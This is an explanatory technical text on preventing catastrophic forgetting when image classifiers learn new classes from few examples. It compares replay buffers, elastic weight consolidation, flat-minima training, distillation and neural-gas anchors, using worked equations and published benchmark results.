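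The guarantee also covers only the average loss on stored examples. A-GEM allows a step that lowers the loss on stored cats by more than it raises the loss on stored dogs. GEM would block that step if cats and dogs came from different tasks. Consistent with this, Chaudhry and colleagues found less forgetting on the worst-affected task with GEM and a better average with A-GEM. A-GEM was also about 100 times faster and needed about a tenth of the memory.

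Despite this efficiency, A-GEM helps little in class-incremental tests. On CIFAR-10, it finished within about three points of no protection at every buffer size. When the model knew which pair of classes to choose between, A-GEM reached 83.88%, against 61% for no protection. A-GEM probably does poorly in class-incremental tests partly because it at best holds the buffer loss steady, while plain replay lowers it. This is consistent with the 2019 experiments by Chaudhry and colleagues, in which A-GEM never fully learned its stored examples, while experience replay learned them perfectly.

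### When the new classes have five examples each

Most of this evidence comes from updates with hundreds or thousands of new pictures per class. With only five per class, the balance between old and new depends heavily on how the engineer fills the batches. Suppose the buffer holds 20 pictures for each of 60 base classes and a session adds five pictures for each of five new classes. If the engineer pools the two sets, only 25 of the 1,225 pictures are new, and each old class outnumbers each new one by four to one. If half of every batch is new, as in experience replay, each new class appears twelve times as often as each old one.

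A classifier trained on these proportions becomes biased toward the more frequent class. If a photo fit dog and pot equally well, the classifier would give dog four times the probability of pot in the first case, and pot twelve times the probability of dog in the second. The proportions therefore affect the balance between stability and plasticity, even if an engineer never chose them deliberately. iCaRL's nearest-prototype rule avoids this bias because it compares each image with the mean of each class, which does not depend on how often the class appears. However, a mean of five pictures may lie far from the true centre of the class.

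The network may also memorise the buffer, because it trains on the same few pictures repeatedly. Chaudhry and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They stored one example of each of the ten digits, and the second task used the same digits rotated. When they trained the network on the ten stored examples alone, its accuracy on the first task fell from 85% to 40%. When they trained on the stored examples together with the second task's data, the network still memorised all ten, but its accuracy on the first task stayed higher than after training on the second task alone, because the new data limited the overfitting. The new data no longer helped when the two tasks contradicted each other, as when an upside-down 2 looks like a 5, and accuracy fell to 30%.

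They conclude that the strength of this effect depends on the number of new examples. Their second task came with a full training set, so a five-shot session of 25 pictures would presumably offer much weaker protection. Memorisation also makes the buffer useless for measuring stability. The loss on stored dog photos can be near zero while accuracy on other dog photos falls, so the engineer needs a separate set of old pictures for testing.

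A small buffer is also likely to leave out rare kinds of photos. If 2% of the base dog photos show dogs in snow, 20 randomly chosen photos have a 67% chance of including none. An update can then ruin the model's recognition of dogs in snow, and the buffer will have no photos of them to prevent this. Herding doesn't solve the problem, because it chooses photos to match the class average, and a rare kind of photo hardly affects that average.

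Published five-shot results for iCaRL are poor. *Few-shot Class-Incremental Learning via Generative Co-Memory Regularization* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its accuracy on CIFAR-100 falls from 64.10% on 60 base classes to 13.73% after eight sessions of five new classes each. A model that learned nothing after the base session would have ended at 0.6 × 64.10% = 38.46%. On the bird benchmark, iCaRL ends at 21.16%, only four points above the 17.18% for plain fine-tuning. The stored pictures are not necessarily to blame, because iCaRL also retrains its whole feature extractor in every session, and 25 new pictures are a weak basis for that. Still, the CIFAR-100 result shows that a method that works well with 500 pictures per class can, with five, do worse than no update at all.

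### Replay without the old pictures

When developers may not keep the old data, a model can rehearse on substitutes, such as pictures of the old classes produced by a trained generator. Kong, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *Hybrid Memory Replay* that the generated pictures may not match their labels, and that the generator itself has to learn new classes without forgetting old ones. Even so, a 2022 method called data-free replay does far better than iCaRL in Bao and colleagues' comparison, with accuracy falling from 74.40% to 50.14% on CIFAR-100. A model that kept its initial accuracy on the old classes but learned none of the new ones would have ended at 44.64%.

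Kong and colleagues instead compress each task's data into a few synthetic images, optimised to carry as much training information as possible. These worked better than real images when the buffer was small but worse as it grew, probably because the compression discards detail that more synthetic images cannot restore. Mixing the two kinds worked better than using either alone. The synthetic images must be made from the real ones while that data is still available.

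A model can also rehearse on stored representations instead of images. This requires a fixed feature extractor, because stored representations become outdated when the extractor changes, which is why iCaRL keeps images. Bao and colleagues' generative co-memory regularisation works this way. "Generative" refers to the base session, in which they fine-tune a pretrained vision transformer to classify the base classes and to reconstruct its own features after 75% of them have been masked out. The method does not generate old examples. After the base session, it freezes the feature extractor and stores the mean representation of each class (a vector of 768 numbers) and the classifier's weights.

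In each few-shot session, training starts from the stored weights and minimises three losses. The first is cross-entropy on the new images. The second penalises the classifier for misclassifying the stored class means, which is replay with one averaged example per class. The third keeps the representations of new images apart from the stored means of other classes. Tao and colleagues' neural-gas method also stores points in feature space instead of images.

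On CIFAR-100, the method's accuracy falls from 85.52% to 58.84% after eight five-shot sessions. It falls from 87.38% to 59.85% on miniImageNet and from 80.64% to 59.87% on the bird dataset, where two older methods finish slightly higher. Much of this accuracy comes from the feature extractor, which Bao and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet. Because miniImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, the network had probably already been trained on pictures of the "new" classes. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining "leaks information". With a smaller network and no pretraining, the method ended at 56.24% on CIFAR-100, 0.13 points ahead of the best competitor.

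When Bao and colleagues set the weight of the two memory-based losses to zero, final accuracy fell by 2.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 5.3 on miniImageNet, so the memory itself provides a real but modest gain. On CIFAR-100, a model that started at the same 85.52% and was never updated after that would have scored 51.3%, 7.5 points below the full method.

### What a buffer costs

Storage is the smallest drawback of a replay buffer for pictures as small as CIFAR's. ResNet18, a common small network, has about 11 million parameters, which take up as much space as some 14,500 uncompressed CIFAR pictures. A buffer of 1,200 larger pictures, at 224 by 224 pixels, takes about 180 megabytes before compression. Class means take far less space, roughly 3 megabytes for 1,000 classes.

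Privacy is a harder problem to solve, because a buffer of real pictures keeps people's data for as long as the model goes on learning. If a phone maker ships the buffer on its phones, every customer receives those pictures. Storing class means instead reduces the exposure, but how much depends on what a class represents. In face recognition, each class is a person, so a class mean is still a record of one person's face.

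Replay adds little computing time. On CIFAR-100, Chaudhry and colleagues measured 87 seconds for plain fine-tuning, 116 for experience replay and 230 for A-GEM. More elaborate schemes can be much slower. On CIFAR-10, Buzzega and colleagues needed about 2.5 hours for DER and 300 hours for Meta-Experience Replay, which is designed to align the gradients of old and new examples.

Retraining on all the data, called joint training, takes more computation than replay and gives a better model. With 30,000 base pictures and 25 new ones, one pass over all the data processes 30,025 pictures, about 600 times as many as the 50 processed in one pass over the new pictures and an equal number of replayed ones. On CIFAR-10, joint training scored seven points higher in accuracy than the best result with 5,120 stored pictures, and 27 points higher than the best with 200. A phone cannot do the computation joint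 training needs, and usually lacks the data. A company that still has its training set and updates its model a few times a year probably can, and using a small buffer instead would save computing time but make the model considerably less accurate.

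## Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) lets a phone maker that can't ship old pictures ship information about the old parameters instead. It stores each parameter's value at the end of the base session and an estimate of how much the old classes depend on that parameter. Later training can still change any parameter, but changing an important one adds a penalty to the loss. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu et al., 2016) compares the penalty to a spring that pulls each parameter back to its old value and is stiffer for more important parameters.

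### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

Let D_A be the old data, D_B the new data and θ the parameters. If the two datasets are independent, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − constant

The first term on the right is the new task's loss with its sign reversed. The second is the old task's posterior, which describes how plausible each setting of the parameters is given the old data. With this posterior, an engineer could train on the new data alone and get the same result as training on both datasets. But for a network with millions of parameters, the exact posterior is too complicated to compute.

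EWC approximates it with a Gaussian centred on θ*, the parameters at the end of the old training. At a maximum of the log posterior the slope is zero, so the first term that matters in its expansion is quadratic:

log p(θ | D_A) ≈ constant − ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

H contains the second derivatives of the negative log posterior, which measure how sharply the old fit worsens as the parameters move. EWC replaces H with the Fisher information matrix and keeps only its diagonal, one value Fᵢ per parameter. Reversing the signs gives the loss that EWC minimises:

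L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

The penalty strength, λ, sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

Suppose a model has two parameters, both at 0 after the old task, with Fisher values of 9 and 0.1. The new task's loss is ½(θ₁ − 1)² + ½(θ₂ − 1)², which is lowest when both parameters are 1, and λ is 1. Setting each derivative of the penalized loss to zero gives (θᵢ − 1) + Fᵢθᵢ = 0, or θᵢ = 1 / (1 + Fᵢ). The first parameter settles at 0.1 and the second at about 0.91.

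With EWC, the new loss falls from 1 to 0.41, and the old loss rises by about 0.09 if the approximation holds. Plain fine-tuning would bring the new loss to zero but raise the old loss by 4.55. A uniform penalty, with the average Fisher value of 4.55 on both parameters, would hold both parameters at 0.18, leaving the new loss at 0.67 and raising the old loss by 0.15. EWC therefore does better than the uniform penalty on both tasks.

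### Estimating the Fisher information

The Fisher value of a parameter is

Fᵢ = E_x E_y [(∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²]

where x is an old picture and y is a label drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities. For each picture, the engineer computes the gradient of the log probability of every possible label, squares it, and averages the squares using the model's probabilities as weights. She then averages over pictures. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) notes that the Fisher matrix locally approximates the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A parameter therefore has a high Fisher value if a small change to it would noticeably change the model's predictions on old pictures.

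Computing a gradient for every label is slow, so many programmers compute only the gradient for the correct label, which gives the "empirical Fisher". This value is much smaller than the exact Fisher when the model is confident in the correct label. If the model gives a dog photo a probability p of being a dog, the photo contributes p(1 − p) to the exact Fisher value of the dog logit, but (1 − p)² to the empirical one. These are 0.09 and 0.01 at p = 0.9, and 0.0099 and 0.0001 at p = 0.99.

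An even cruder shortcut averages the gradients over a batch before squaring them. If two pictures have gradients of +1 and −1, this gives 0, whereas averaging the squares gives 1. According to van de Ven's *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025), the popular software libraries Avalanche and PyCIL use this shortcut, so it is probably the most common version in published work.

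Van de Ven compared the estimates on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes, and told the model which task each test picture came from. Accuracy was 69.53% without EWC, 83.28% with the empirical Fisher, 83.38% with the batched version and 84.91% with the exact Fisher. Computing the exact Fisher on only 500 old pictures gave 84.57% and added less than a minute to about ten minutes of training. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) avoids the separate calculation by reusing the squared gradients that some optimisers already accumulate during training. EWC worked significantly better with either this substitute or the Fisher than with equal weights on all parameters.

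### The original experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits. They created each new task by shuffling the pixels of every picture in the same way, so the labels stayed the same but the network had to learn a new input pattern. With plain training, the network lost the earlier tasks. A uniform penalty preserved the first task better but kept the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned both, and the error rate grew only modestly as they added tasks. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting on shuffled and rotated digits but made learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

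Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained one network on ten Atari games in turn. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. With plain training, the total across the ten games stayed below 1 because the network never learned more than one game at a time. With EWC it learned several, but scored lower than ten separate networks would have. The system also had a replay memory for each game and a few parameters reserved for each one, so EWC was not its only protection against forgetting.

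Kirkpatrick et al. checked the Fisher estimates by adding random noise to the weights of a network trained on one game. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values did less damage than noise spread evenly, so the estimates carried information about importance. But noise confined to directions that should not have affected the output did just as much damage as the concentrated noise. The Fisher estimates were therefore too low for some important weights.

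### Adding classes without task labels

The shuffled-digit tasks all had the same ten labels, whereas the photo album gains new ones. To measure how much this matters, Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, split the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each and tested the same methods in three ways. In the task-incremental test, the model was given the pair each digit came from. In the domain-incremental test, it was not given the pair and only had to classify the digit as the first or second of its pair. In the class-incremental test, it had to identify the digit itself.

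| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.19% | 59.21% | 19.90% |
| EWC | 98.64% | 63.95% | 20.01% |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 99.09% | 65.36% | 19.99% |
| Replay of generated digits, with distillation | 99.61% | 96.83% | 91.79% |
| Joint training | 99.66% | 98.42% | 97.94% |

A model that recognises only the last two digits scores about 20%, so EWC made almost no difference in the class-incremental test. On shuffled digits, EWC reached 94.31% in the domain-incremental version and 25.04% when the network also had to identify the shuffle.

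EWC fails here because neither its penalty on parameter changes nor the new data trains the model to distinguish old classes from new ones. Suppose a model has learned to classify 0s and 1s. For an image of a 0, it outputs a logit of 5 for "0" and 1 for "1". It then trains only on 2s and 3s. The weights for the "2" and "3" outputs had no effect on the old task, so their Fisher values are zero and they can change freely. The new data contains no 0s, so nothing penalises a high "2" logit on a 0. If training raises that logit to 8, the model classifies the 0 as a 2, even if no old parameter has changed. With a task label, the model compares only the "0" and "1" logits and still classifies the image correctly. Increasing λ doesn't solve this because it strengthens the penalty only on the old parameters and leaves the new outputs unconstrained.

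### When the old model is confident

Engineers compute Fisher values after training, when the model classifies most old pictures correctly and with high confidence. The gradients are then close to zero, and so are the Fisher values. Van de Ven and Tolias suggest that they needed values of λ several orders of magnitude larger than usual because their task, telling two digits apart, was easy and so produced very small Fisher values.

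A larger λ can compensate when all the Fisher values are too small, but it can't correct the relative weights of different pictures. With the empirical Fisher and two classes, a picture that the model classifies correctly with probability 0.6 counts 1,600 times as much as one it classifies correctly with probability 0.99, even though an update can still make the model misclassify the second picture. In few-shot updates, this weighting probably also weakens the protection of recently added classes. Once a network has memorised its five pot pictures, their gradients are nearly zero, so EWC would do little to protect the pot class in the next session.

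Related methods measure importance differently. Synaptic Intelligence adds up how much each parameter's movements lowered the loss during training. This needs no calculation afterwards, but the engineer must record it during the base session, so it can't be used on a model that someone else has already trained. Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) measures how strongly each parameter affects the length of the logit vector, and needs no labels. Its scores do not vanish when the model is confident, but they can protect the wrong parameters. For logits of 3, 0 and −4, the vector's length is 5, and MAS weights the outputs by 0.6, 0 and 0.8, which gives the most protection to the class that the model considers least likely.

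Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, describe both problems and propose reversing the sign of every logit when computing the Fisher values. A confident correct answer then produces a large gradient, as a confident mistake normally would. With logits of 5 and 0, for example, the factor (1 − p)² for the correct class rises from about 0.00004 to 0.99. If one logit is far below all the others, that class gets nearly all the reversed probability, which can bring back the problem with MAS. Liu and Chang consider such cases rare.

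The EWC-DR experiments started with 50 base classes and added five more in each of ten sessions, with no stored examples and no task labels. Each new class came with its full training data, hundreds of images or more. Online EWC, one of the comparison methods, keeps a single running total of Fisher values instead of a separate penalty for each session.

| Method | CIFAR-100, final accuracy | ImageNet subset, final accuracy |
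|---|---|---|
| EWC | 11.53% | 5.76% |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 11.33% | 4.80% |
| Online EWC | 26.36% | 16.12% |
| MAS | 29.09% | 13.72% |
| EWC-DR | 44.88% | 58.94% |

On the ImageNet subset, EWC did little better than a model that could recognize only the last five classes. EWC-DR must have learned and kept some new classes, because perfect accuracy on the 50 base classes alone would give only 50% overall. Its result is much better than the digit experiments would suggest for a method that only changes the importance scores.

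Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, did not find the same advantage. On ImageNet-R, a set of 200 classes that includes drawings and sculptures, EWC-DR reached 56.87% and plain EWC reached 59.81%. The choice of λ may explain part of the disagreement. Liu and Chang built their experiments on PyCIL, whose batched Fisher estimate needs a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. If they did not raise λ enough, their plain EWC had almost no effect.

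Wiest corrects the imbalance between pictures by dividing each picture's squared gradients by the squared size of the loss gradient at the model's outputs:

Fᵢ = average of gᵢ² / (‖p − y‖² + τ)

Here gᵢ is the gradient for parameter i, p − y is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, and τ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each picture then has about the same influence, unless the model fits it almost perfectly. In that case, τ outweighs the gradient and the picture's influence shrinks again.

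In a small network trained with 5% of its labels deliberately wrong, the mislabelled examples accounted for 78% of the total importance under the empirical Fisher and 5% after the correction. On held-out ImageNet-R images, the correction raised accuracy by 2.00 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). On TRACE, a series of language tasks, the corrected and uncorrected versions performed about equally. None of these experiments used few-shot updates.

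### One number per parameter

A full Fisher matrix for ResNet18's 11 million parameters would have about 120 trillion entries, so EWC keeps only the diagonal. This discards information about how parameters jointly affect the loss. If the old loss is ½(θ₁ − θ₂)², only the difference between the two parameters matters, so raising both by 0.5 leaves the loss unchanged. With λ at 1, however, the diagonal penalty for that change is 0.25. If the old loss is ½(θ₁ + θ₂)², the same change raises the loss by 0.5, but the penalty is still 0.25. The penalty is therefore too large in the first case and too small in the second. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) captures some of these interactions by keeping a single direction across all parameters instead of the diagonal, but its method relies on a property of diffusion models, a type of image generator.

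Averaging over pictures loses information too. If a parameter matters only for dogs in snow, and such pictures are 2% of the base dog photos, the other 98% lower its average importance. EWC also computes the Fisher values at the old parameters and keeps them fixed, so the values become less accurate as training moves the network away from those parameters.

Elastic weight consolidation also takes a lot of storage. Storing an old value and a Fisher value for every parameter of ResNet18 takes as much space as about 29,000 uncompressed CIFAR pictures, far more than the replay buffers of 200 to 5,120 pictures described earlier. Its advantage over a buffer is that it doesn't store anyone's photos.

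### Choosing the penalty strength

In principle, the Bayesian derivation determines λ. If the Fisher values are averages over the old pictures and the new loss is an average over the new ones, λ should be the number of old pictures divided by the number of new ones, which is 1,200 for 30,000 base pictures and a five-shot session of 25. But the approximations are so rough that engineers have to tune λ. In the two-parameter example, a λ of 0.01 lets the parameters settle at 0.92 and 0.999, which gives the old task almost no protection. A λ of 100 holds them at about 0.001 and 0.09, so the model learns almost nothing new.

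A large λ also limits the learning rate. Gradient descent on a quadratic loss diverges if the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2. With a λ of 100, the curvature for the first parameter is 901, so any learning rate above about 0.002 diverges. This is a problem for few-shot updates, which need larger learning rates.

Tuning λ properly requires old test pictures, and a phone that receives only Fisher values has none. Copying a value from another paper is risky because the best λ depends heavily on the method used to compute the Fisher values. The phone maker could instead hold back some base classes, test few-shot updates on them before release, and ship the λ that worked best. That λ would suit an owner's new classes only if they resembled the held-out ones.

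### Preparing the base model with flat minima

EWC measures which parameter changes would harm performance on the old classes and discourages them. An alternative is to train the base model so that small changes do little harm. A minimum of the loss is flat if the loss stays low over a wide region around it, and sharp if the loss rises steeply. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Incremental Few-Shot Learning by Finding Flat Minima* (Shi, Chen et al., 2021) introduces F2M, which looks for a flat region in the base session and keeps all later updates inside it.

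In each step of base training, they add random noise of at most b = 0.01 to the weights in the last few layers of the feature extractor and compute the loss. They repeat this two to four times with different noise, then update the original weights using the average gradient. The loss has two parts:

L = cross-entropy + λ · average of ‖p_c − p_c*‖²

The cross-entropy term favours weights that still separate the base classes after the noise. The other term keeps the prototypes from moving, where p_c and p_c* are the prototypes of base class c before and after the noise. They need to stay in place because the method stores the base prototypes once and can't recompute them without the old images.

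In a few-shot session, the feature extractor trains for six passes over the new pictures and a few saved examples from earlier few-shot sessions. The loss compares each picture with the prototypes of all the classes so far, a comparison that EWC lacks. The method then clamps every weight to within b of its value after the base session. If b is 0.01 and training has moved a weight from 0.30 to 0.34, clamping sets it to 0.31. The model classifies a picture by finding the nearest prototype.

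The base training did produce a flatter minimum. When Shi and colleagues added random noise to the finished weights, the average squared change in the training loss was 0.05, compared with 0.30 after standard training. These are the final accuracies after all five-shot sessions:

| Method | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on all data, corrected for class imbalance | 45.28% | 44.85% | 61.08% |
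| F2M | 44.67% | 44.65% | 60.26% |
| Standard base training, then a frozen extractor with prototypes | 43.83% | 43.88% | 58.12% |
| FSLL | 42.22% | 42.87% | 55.82% |
| Plain joint training | 40.08% | 40.29% | 56.78% |
| iCaRL | 39.49% | 40.29% | 45.60% |

F2M comes within a point of retraining on all the data, but it beats a network with a frozen feature extractor by only 0.8 points on the first two datasets and 2.1 on the bird dataset. Shi and colleagues did not test EWC. The method in the table most similar to EWC is FSLL, which updates only a few parameters and keeps them near their old values. It scored lower than the frozen network on all three datasets.

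Their iCaRL result also changes how the replay experiments should be interpreted. After tuning iCaRL themselves, they got 39.49% on CIFAR-100, compared with the 13.73% published earlier. Their version would have scored about 39.49% if it had kept its base accuracy and learned nothing new, so much of the collapse in the older figure came from poor tuning.

On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning without any of F2M's safeguards ended at 6.45% accuracy. Clamping alone, which limits how far the weights can move, raised this to 42.55% after standard base training. Flat-minima training without clamping reached only 36.01%, so most of the protection comes from clamping.

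F2M's accuracy on new classes remains low. With b at 0.01, accuracy on the 60 base classes fell from 64.81% to 59.73% over the eight few-shot sessions, and accuracy on the 40 new classes ended at 21.86%. Doubling b to 0.02 raised new-class accuracy to 22.52%, but larger values lowered accuracy on both base and new classes.

The flat region is small, and Shi and colleagues warn that it may leave too little room to learn from more than a few examples per class. In such cases, they suggest searching for a wider, less flat region and using EWC inside it. Either region has to be found during base training, so neither approach can help a model that is already on customers' phones.

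## Distillation and anchored features

Distillation trains the updated model to give the same outputs as the model before the update. It needs only the model from the base session, so an engineer can use it on a classifier already on customers' phones. Feature anchoring, a related method, preserves the network's representations of a few stored pictures instead of its outputs. Both methods constrain what the network computes rather than how far its weights move. "Dataset distillation", as in *CD2* (2026), is a different technique that condenses a training set into a few synthetic samples for a replay memory.

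### Learning without Forgetting

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, use the new pictures both to teach the new classes and to preserve the old ones. In the photo album, their method would run the five pot pictures through the old classifier and record the probabilities it gives the old classes. It would then add an output for pots and train only that output's weights, as a warm-up. Finally, it would train the whole network to minimise

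L = L_new + λₒ · L_old

L_new is the cross-entropy on the pot labels, and λₒ, usually 1, sets the weight of the old behaviour. L_old compares the updated network's outputs for the old classes with the recorded ones:

L_old = −Σₖ qₖ log q̂ₖ, with qₖ = exp(oₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ / T)

Both sums run over the old classes. The oₖ are the old model's logits, and q̂ₖ is the same expression with the updated model's logits.

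Raising the temperature, T, softens the probabilities. Suppose the old classifier gives a photo of a pot logits of 4 for food, 2 for furniture and 0 for dog. The probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 1, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 2. The derivative of L_old with respect to an updated logit is (q̂ₖ − qₖ) / T. If training lowers the dog logit from 0 to −2, this derivative is about −0.014 at T = 1 and −0.027 at T = 2, so the loss pushes the logit back up about twice as strongly at the higher temperature. Softening therefore helps preserve the small probabilities, which reflect what else the picture resembles. Li and Hoiem chose T = 2 after testing several values, but other ways of comparing the outputs worked almost as well.

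They tested the method on AlexNet, an early image network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 object classes, to which they added either 200 bird species or the ten handwritten digits. These are the accuracies afterwards:

| Method | Objects, after birds | Birds | Objects, after digits | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network, new layers on top | 57.0% | 52.5% | 57.1% | 98.5% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 50.9% | 57.0% | 47.0% | 99.3% |
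| Learning without Forgetting | 54.7% | 57.7% | 49.8% | 99.3% |
| Joint training | 55.3% | 56.6% | 57.0% | 99.3% |

The frozen network keeps its original accuracy on the objects. Learning the birds lowered that accuracy by 6.1 points with plain fine-tuning and by 2.3 with distillation, which also learned the birds slightly better. Learning the digits lowered it by 10.1 and 7.3 points, so distillation prevented a much smaller share of the loss. Li and Hoiem had expected this, because a network's outputs on handwritten digits contain little information about how it recognises dogs. Distillation also preserved less accuracy in VGG, a larger network, which lost 8.2 points on the objects after learning the birds (18.1 with fine-tuning).

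Simpler remedies did worse. Cutting the learning rate of the shared layers to a tenth left 52.2% on the objects and 54.9% on the birds. A uniform penalty on weight changes also gave a worse trade-off, probably because many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the outputs. The warm-up mattered most for plain fine-tuning, which without it fell to 42.5% on the objects.

### Why few examples weaken it

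The bird experiment had 5,994 training pictures, while a five-shot session has 25. With 60 old classes, distillation on 25 pictures constrains 1,500 output probabilities in a network that may have 11 million parameters. Many different settings of those parameters reproduce the recorded outputs but give different predictions for other photos. The loss preserves the old model's behaviour on images similar to the pot pictures, but the network's prediction for a dog in snow can change without raising L_old. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) explains that distillation helps when the old and new tasks are similar.

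Most of this freedom comes from the feature extractor. If only the head were trained, gradient steps would move its weight vectors only along the representations of the 25 pictures, so matching the old logits exactly on all 25 would generally leave the old weight vectors unchanged. When the extractor is trained too, the 25 pictures can change the representation of every old photo.

Li and Hoiem came closest to a few-shot test when they cut the bird data to 30%, 10% and 3%. The smallest set had about 180 pictures for 200 species. Distillation still did better than fine-tuning on both tasks, but its advantage shrank. Distillation may have protected less, or there may have been less damage to prevent because the dataset was smaller.

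Distillation has another weakness when old and new classes share one head, and more pictures would not remove it. The softmax in L_old covers only the old classes, so L_old doesn't change if all the old logits fall by the same amount. Suppose a dog photo has logits of 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 0 for beach, and 1 for the new pot class. If an update lowers the first three by 3.5, L_old is unchanged, but the dog logit is now 0.5, below the pot logit of 1, and the model answers "pot". The experiments with birds and digits could not reveal this, because the model was given the task each test picture came from. Without stored pictures, distillation reached only 11.7% accuracy in Rebuffi and colleagues' class-incremental test, which added two classes at a time.

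Copying errors accumulate over a series of updates. *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* (2021) extends the loss to a sequence by adding one distillation term for each earlier task, but the recorded outputs come from the latest model rather than the original. If each model agreed with its predecessor on 95% of old photos, and the disagreements were independent, about 60% of the photos would keep the same answer through ten updates. Dark Experience Replay avoids this by storing the original logits.

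### Neural gas and the few-shot benchmark

In the study that set the few-shot benchmark, Tao and colleagues replaced distillation with anchors in feature space. They place the anchors with a neural gas, a set of points, or nodes, that spread out to cover the data. After the base session, they fit 400 nodes to the representations of the base pictures. For each representation f, the method ranks the nodes by distance and moves the centre m of the i-th nearest one:

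m ← m + η · exp(−i / α) · (f − m)

With η = 0.02 and α = 1, the nearest node moves 0.7% of the way to f, the second nearest moves 0.3%, and distant nodes barely move. The method also links the two nodes nearest to f and deletes links that no picture has renewed for a long time, so the links record which regions of the feature space are neighbours.

Each finished node has a centre, a variance for each feature, a class label, and the base picture whose representation is closest to the centre. The method therefore stores old pictures as well as points in feature space. During a few-shot session, the anchor loss penalises movement of the stored pictures' representations:

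L_anchor = Σ (m̂ − m)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ (m̂ − m)

Here m̂ is the updated network's representation of a node's stored picture, Λ is the diagonal matrix of variances, and the sum runs over the old nodes. A drift of 0.5 adds 2.5 to the loss for a feature with a variance of 0.1, but only 0.125 for a feature with a variance of 2. This resembles the penalty in elastic weight consolidation, but it constrains features rather than parameters. Features that vary widely can change more because old and new classes may share them.

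The method adds one node for each new class and applies a min-max loss. The "min" term pulls the new pictures' representations towards their class's node. The "max" term pushes that node away from linked nodes of other classes until they are a margin ξ apart. If ξ is 10, a linked node at distance 7 adds 3 to the loss and one at distance 12 adds nothing. The total loss is the cross-entropy on the new pictures plus 0.5 times the anchor loss and 0.005 times the min-max loss.

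On CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet, Tao and colleagues used 60 base classes and eight sessions of five new classes. The bird dataset had 100 base species and ten sessions of ten new species. Every new class had five training pictures. In each few-shot session, they trained for 100 passes with all the new pictures in one batch. They averaged the results over ten random choices of pictures.

They compared their method with iCaRL and two other distillation methods that store old pictures. EEIL adds a distillation loss to ordinary cross-entropy training. NCM, as they call it, compares representations by angle to reduce the bias towards classes with more data. The last row in this table of bird accuracies is a calculation for a model that never updates and gets every new species wrong:

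| Method | Base session | After one few-shot session | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 68.68% | 44.81% | 17.18% |
| NCM | 68.68% | 57.12% | 19.87% |
| iCaRL | 68.68% | 52.65% | 21.16% |
| EEIL | 68.68% | 53.63% | 22.11% |
| Anchor loss only | 68.68% | 61.01% | 24.85% |
| Anchor and min-max loss | 68.68% | 62.49% | 26.28% |
| Joint training | 68.68% | 62.43% | 35.60% |
| No update | 68.68% | 62.44% | 34.34% |

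The full method beat the three distillation methods, even though Tao and colleagues had raised those methods' accuracies by 2 to 8.7 points by tuning their learning rates. But it finished eight points below a model that was never updated. Joint training, which Tao and colleagues treat as the upper bound, stayed within 1.3 points of that model's accuracy throughout. It probably learned little about the new species because each had only five pictures, while each base species had about 30. Shi and colleagues later corrected joint training for this imbalance and, with different training settings, reached 61.08% on the birds. Joint training's original 35.60% is therefore a poor estimate of what is possible.

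Results on the other datasets were similar. With ResNet18, the method ended at 29.37% on CIFAR-100 and 24.42% on miniImageNet, while the next best methods had 15.85% and 19.58%. A model without updates would have ended at about 38% and 37%. On miniImageNet, the method's accuracy on the base classes fell from 61.31% to at most 24.42 / 0.6 = 40.7%, which assumes it got every new-class image wrong. One likely reason is that the cross-entropy loss covers only new images, so it still pushes the old classes' logits down. The anchors hold the features in place but not the head's weight vectors.

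### Distillation compared with anchors

Tao and colleagues also combined the different losses on miniImageNet:

| Losses added to cross-entropy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Distillation | 18.69% |
| Distillation and min-max | 20.55% |
| Anchor | 21.80% |
| Anchor, without the variance weights | 21.36% |
| Anchor and "min" term | 24.18% |
| Anchor and "max" term | 23.80% |
| Anchor and min-max | 24.42% |
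| Anchor, min-max and distillation | 23.49% |

Distillation alone did three points worse than the anchor loss alone. Adding distillation to the full method lowered accuracy in all eight few-shot sessions, by up to 2.6 points. Tao and colleagues again blame the large learning rate that few-shot classes need, which they say makes the old logits unstable.

The mathematics supports part of this. At the first step the updated model is identical to the old one, so q̂ₖ = qₖ and the distillation loss has no gradient. The step is therefore the same as in plain fine-tuning, and a large learning rate can move the logits a long way before distillation starts to pull them back. Tao and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 for the few-shot sessions on this dataset, 100 times the final rate of base training.

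However, the anchor loss is also weakest near the starting point, so a large learning rate should harm it too. The other argument, that features contain more information than logits, explains the difference better. ResNet18 represents an image with 512 numbers, and 60 logits constrain at most 60 directions in that space.

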